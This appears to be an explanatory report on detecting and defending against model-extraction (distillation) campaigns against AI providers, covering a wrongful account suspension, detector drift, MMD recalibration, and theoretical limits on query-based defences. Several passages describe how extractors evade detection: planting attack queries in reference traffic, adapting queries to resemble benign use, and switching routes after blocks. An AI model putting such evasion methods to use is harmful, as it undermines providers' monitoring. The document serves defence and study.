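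The traffic looks a lot like extraction. Six linked accounts moved to a new model on its first day, ask about one narrow subject, and keep requesting the model's reasoning. The provider automatically suspends any flagged cluster with more than 1,000 blocked reasoning requests, so the accounts stop working overnight. The suspension notice lists the accounts, the dates and the reason, and explains how to appeal.

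The company appeals in the morning. It sends its list of questions, the program that ran the test, a published report on an earlier model and a written statement that it doesn't train models on the answers. An analyst who had no part in the rule checks these against the provider's records:

- All six accounts use the company's payment card and email domain, so the links are correct and nobody tried to hide them.
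- The questions match the list, apart from a few that the company used to test its connection.
- The provider's stored hashes show that the company sent most of the same questions to the previous model in spring.
- The company received 22,200 answers. At 600 tokens each, that is about 13 million tokens, far less than the reported campaigns collected.

The analyst restores the accounts that afternoon because the list of questions is fixed, the test was nearly finished and the company has a reputation to lose. None of this proves what the company will do with the answers, and a distiller could pose as an evaluator.

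To correct the mistake, the provider switches the accounts back on and refunds the charge for the blocked requests, which is $13.50 at the earlier price if they averaged 1,500 tokens. The analyst removes the suspicion from the accounts' records and withdraws any indicators already sent to other providers. The company replaces the "reasoning" field with a request for a short explanation.

The provider also records that the company is an evaluator, but limits the exemption to the registered questions and an agreed volume, and sets a date to review it. Without those limits, anyone who took over the accounts could extract the model undisturbed. Finally, the provider changes the automatic rule to impose a joint rate limit, and lets only a person suspend a paying business.

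The company lost about half a day. If the provider had altered the answers instead, the company might have told its banks that the model got 80% of the questions right when the true figure was 90%, and nobody would have known to appeal.

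## Updating detectors as attackers change methods

Detectors lose accuracy when attackers find new ways to collect answers or when honest customers start using the service differently. New attack methods usually lower the true positive rate, while changes in honest traffic usually raise the false positive rate and can also make attacks harder to detect.

A detector can become less accurate because attackers have changed their methods, because benign traffic has changed, or both. To tell these causes apart, a provider can add recorded queries from old campaigns to its current traffic. If the detector still catches those campaigns but analysts keep finding others in different ways, attackers have probably changed their methods. If known honest customers set off more alarms than they used to, the benign traffic has changed.

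### False alarms after a product launch

Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows a day with the MMD test. Benign windows score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00013, and the threshold is 0.0004, so about 10 benign windows a day exceed it. The provider then launches a coding agent whose requests contain files and program output. A window made up entirely of these requests would score 0.1 against the old benign traffic.

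MMD² scales with the square of the share, so agent requests that make up 4% of a window add 0.1 × 0.04², or 0.00016, to the window's score. The table shows what happens at the old threshold as use of the product grows, assuming the scores follow a bell curve and vary by chance as much as before.

| Agent's share of requests | Added to the average score | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
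| 2% | 0.00004 | 28 |
| 4% | 0.00016 | 320 |
| 6% | 0.00036 | 3,800 |
| 8% | 0.00064 | 9,700 |

When the agent's share triples from 2% to 6%, the number of false alarms grows more than a hundredfold, although the provider might dismiss the rise from 10 to 28 as a bad week.

Adding agent requests to the benign reference in the right proportion brings the scores back to normal, but the proportion keeps changing. If agent requests made up 4% of the reference, the detector would again produce about 320 false alarms a day once they reached 8% of traffic. Comparing agent traffic only with earlier agent traffic avoids this problem, but at launch there is no earlier agent traffic. The provider could collect some from staff and invited testers, although they may not use the product as customers will.

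Recalibration can also make extraction harder to detect. A distiller who collects coding sessions sends requests much like the agent's, so the campaign looks more normal after the update even if the distiller changes nothing.

### When attack queries get into the reference traffic

Recalibrating on recent traffic assumes that the traffic is benign. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't by adding attack queries to the reference traffic and recalculating the threshold. The table gives the percentage of windows that MMD then flagged, averaged over their 14 pairs of attack and benign queries.

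| Attack share in the reference | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

The figures depend almost entirely on the gap between the window's attack share and the reference's. MMD measures how much the two differ but can't show which one is clean. When the gap was five percentage points, it flagged between 57% and 63% of windows in all four cases, including the one where the windows were benign and the reference contained attack traffic. When the gap was zero, it flagged at most 1.1%. It flagged every window of pure attack traffic.

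Contamination of 1% is dangerous because the provider has no sign of it. Detection of the most diluted attacks fell by half while the false positive rate stayed at 1.1%. Contamination of 5% causes an obvious surge in false alarms, but it looks just like the surge after a product launch. If the provider responded by recalibrating on the latest traffic while the campaign still made up 5% of it, the alarms would stop and the detector would then miss the campaign almost every time.

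### How the reported methods changed

In February 2026, Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In a memo to Congress that month, OpenAI said Chinese developers had already moved beyond this method. It described "multi-stage pipelines" that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning from preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

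A copier might have one model invent problems, collect several solutions to each, discard the bad ones and train the student model on comparisons of the rest. Anthropic said distillers wanted either good answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A request to invent a task asks for neither an answer nor the reasoning behind one, so a classifier trained on reasoning requests would probably not block it. Cleaning and grading the solutions produce other kinds of traffic, and a copier can send each stage to a different provider.

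Attackers have also changed the routes they use to reach models. Anthropic's February report described networks that spread accounts across its API and several cloud platforms. By September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI were describing software that switches routes automatically when a provider blocks one. This can make a block look more successful than it was, because suspicious traffic on the blocked route falls to nothing and a team that monitors only that route may conclude that the activity has stopped. The provider has to check whether similar traffic has grown on the other routes since the block.

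New methods haven't fully replaced old ones. Five months after OpenAI's memo, the July campaign against its models again targeted protected reasoning, but with a different technique. Published reports also cover only the attacks that providers detected, so part of the apparent change may come from better detectors. The Tribune reported that OpenAI expects more sophisticated attempts as models improve and copiers look for cheaper ways to imitate them.

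### What evasion cost the attacker in one test

Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew how the MMD detector worked. They started with MeaeQ, an extraction method that selects queries from Wikipedia text, and used it against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Two adapted versions favoured queries that would score closer to benign traffic. All figures in the table are percentages.

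| Attack | Windows flagged, 5% attack share | Windows flagged, 10% or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Adapted, with a penalty for a high score | 70.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Adapted, close to benign traffic | 78.0 | 100.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 |

The attackers lost more than they gained by adapting their attacks. Guessing gets about half of the reviews right, so the adapted surrogate lost about a third of the original's advantage over guessing. The adapted attacks were somewhat harder to detect at a 5% share and no harder at 10%.

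Even the small gain at 5% may not be real. Liu and colleagues describe 50 windows for each setting. If each rate comes from that many, the detector flagged 42, 35 and 39 windows, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The test covers only one attack on one simple task, so it doesn't show that evasion always takes a lot of effort. Liu and colleagues warn that stronger attackers could optimise their queries further while keeping them useful. An attacker who can learn from real people's prompts, as in the SeqKD attack, also has little to disguise, unlike one who needs unusual queries and must work to hide them.

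### A limit on tests of the queries alone

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) gives a partly negative answer to the question of whether a future detector could be good enough that attackers could no longer evade it by changing methods.

Karchmer calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, as PRADA, VarDetect and MMD do. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Completeness resembles a low false positive rate and soundness a high true positive rate, but both are guarantees, so soundness has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

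A defence with both properties could make a model provably safe from copying. To avoid being cut off, a client would have to send queries like a benign client's, and the model would be safe if nobody could learn it from such queries in a reasonable time.

Karchmer's main result covers models that a decision tree can compute when the tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input features. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness.

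The assumption is called learning parity with noise. It concerns a secret string of bits, such as 1011. Someone repeatedly picks positions at random and reports whether the secret has an odd or even number of 1s there, but one report in ten is wrong. Without errors, about as many reports as there are bits would be enough to solve for the secret, much as d + 1 answers reveal a logistic regression. With errors, nobody knows a fast method for long secrets, but nobody has proved that none exists. Karchmer needs the "subexponential" version of the assumption, also unproved, under which the problem stays hard even for someone whose computing time grows very quickly with the length of the secret, but more slowly than exponentially.

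If the assumption holds, an attacker can generate queries that no efficient test can tell from benign ones and still learn more from the answers than an ordinary observer could. The attacker chooses every query in advance (a non-adaptive attack) and does not need to know which defence is in use. Replacing MMD with another statistic or moving the threshold would not help a provider detect this attack.

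The result is narrow, since it concerns small decision trees, which are very different from large language models. Karchmer extends the technique to other kinds of benign traffic in which the features vary independently, but only for models that depend on very few features, roughly 10 out of 1,000. The words in a customer's request are far from independent. The theorem also doesn't establish how many queries an attack on a real service would take, and the number could be impractical. None of the campaigns that providers reported in 2026 resembles such an attack.

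The theorem covers only what the defender can learn from the queries. It does not cover shared payment cards, coordinated timing or false identities, so providers have another reason to work on linking accounts as well as testing content.

Two other theoretical results suggest the same. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no classifiers, one extraction strategy can overcome defences that sometimes return an altered answer, with only a logarithmic increase in queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derived upper bounds on how often stateful detectors can catch an attack, and showed how detection trades off against false positives. They studied attacks that alter an input to make a classifier err, so their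 bounds don't carry over directly to extraction.

### A maintenance routine

Liu and colleagues recommend that a provider keep a trusted "seed" reference, control updates to it, recalibrate the detector regularly by comparing samples of benign traffic with each other, and validate it on recent held-out data. The provider still has to make several more decisions to turn this advice into a routine.

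A provider that recalibrates its detector on recent traffic can wait 30 days before adding that traffic to the reference set, which leaves time to discover an extraction campaign and remove its queries. It should remove traffic only after an investigation, because discarding everything the detector flags lowers the threshold with each recalibration. Suppose the provider sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores and discards everything above it. If it sets the next threshold at the 95th percentile of the remaining traffic, that threshold is at the 90th percentile of all benign traffic. By the fifth threshold, it is at the 77th percentile, and the detector flags nearly a quarter of benign windows.

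Replacing only part of the reference at each update limits the damage from an undetected campaign. If the provider replaces a fifth of it every month and the attacker sends 5% of the new traffic, contamination reaches 1% after one month and 3.7% after six. An analyst who compares the updated reference with the seed would see this slow change and could find its cause before the provider accepts the update.

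The provider should keep the queries from past attacks and planted tests, mix them into current traffic in several proportions, and record how many the detector catches. A sudden drop in detections may have an ordinary cause, such as a change in the request format that makes the encoder read the wrong part of each prompt.

Detectors should be tested against newly commissioned attacks, because a detector can pass every old test and still miss a new method. OpenAI's evaluation, in which the attacking models adapted to the responses they got, is a reasonable template for testing blocks on individual requests. When a test covers a whole window of requests, the attackers should also have to train a surrogate model, because an attack that evades detection but produces a poor copy is not much of a threat.

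A provider can test a new version of a detector by running it alongside the old one. The new version scores the same traffic but triggers no action. Suppose that over two weeks the old version flags 420 windows of traffic and the new one flags 350, with 280 in common. Analysts can compare the versions by investigating only the 210 windows that one flagged and the other didn't. If 6 of the old version's 140 extra alarms and 14 of the new version's 70 are real attacks, the new version has found eight more attacks and raised 78 fewer false alarms. The reduction in false alarms is convincing, but the evidence that the new version finds more attacks is weaker. If the versions were equally good at finding attacks, a split of 14 to 6 or wider would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so the provider might extend the trial.

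A comparison between the old and new versions of a detector favours the new one if the provider keeps banning accounts that the old one flags. The bans remove the attackers the old version can catch and leave those it misses for the new version to find.

If a signal finds no attackers that other signals miss, the provider should decide whether to keep it based on how many false alarms and how much work it adds. A lack of hits doesn't prove that the signal is useless, because attackers may be avoiding the behaviour it detects. Searching for a distinctive prompt from a past campaign takes little work and rarely flags an honest customer, so the provider can leave the search running for years. A location signal that flags many ordinary customers should be removed as soon as it stops finding attackers, but the provider can store its code and test cases in case attackers return to the method.

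Detection thresholds should remain private because an attacker who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Customers and support staff need to know which rule a request broke and how to appeal, but not the score that triggers an alarm.

### Events that call for an immediate update

A monthly schedule is too slow for some changes, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

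| Event | What may go wrong | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model or product | No history of benign use | Traffic from testers, groups of accounts that switch together |
| New request format or encoder | Old and new embeddings don't match | The reference, processed again in the new way |
| Large customer joins | One customer shifts the whole reference | That customer's traffic on its own |
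| Campaign found by other means | The detector missed it | The campaign's own queries, replayed |
| Sharp rise in alarms | Benign traffic changed, or attack queries got into the reference | The trusted seed traffic |
| Sharp fall in alarms | Records stopped arriving, or attackers moved | Old attacks, then other routes |
| New safeguard or mass ban | Attackers change route or method | Similar traffic elsewhere |
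| Outside report of a new method | The detector has no test for it | Old logs, searched for the method |

Providers easily overlook a drop in alarms because it looks like good news. If a detector normally raises 30 false alarms a day, a day with none almost certainly means something has broken.

OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers, Asianet Newsable reported, so one company's discovery can prompt another to update its detectors before the same attackers reach it.

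### How much to keep secret

Detectors are not well suited to the usual practice in cryptography, which is to publish how a cipher works and keep only the key secret, so that others can find mistakes in the design. A detector's threshold is a single number, so a patient attacker may be able to estimate it from bans and refusals, whereas a cipher's key can be too long to guess. Secrecy therefore delays attackers, and delays them longer if the provider changes its thresholds regularly. It would not help against an attack like Karchmer's, which doesn't depend on knowing the defence.

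Outside researchers have already helped improve defences in 2026. Those who recovered encrypted reasoning in July told the companies privately, and the same attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the report, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers' paper is dated August 10, about a month after the tests, so the companies had time to respond before other providers could read about a weakness that might affect them too.

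Secrecy also protects providers from embarrassment, so they are tempted to keep too much private. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) outlines methods that other providers could learn from, but outsiders can't use the outline to check how well those methods work.

A provider could publish much more without greatly helping attackers, including the detector's general design, how it was tested, how false alarms differ between kinds of customer, and how results changed after each update. The provider should keep current thresholds, live indicators and unfixed weaknesses private, but share them with auditors bound by confidentiality. Once a weakness is fixed, there is little reason to hide it, because the attackers who used it already know about it and other providers may not.
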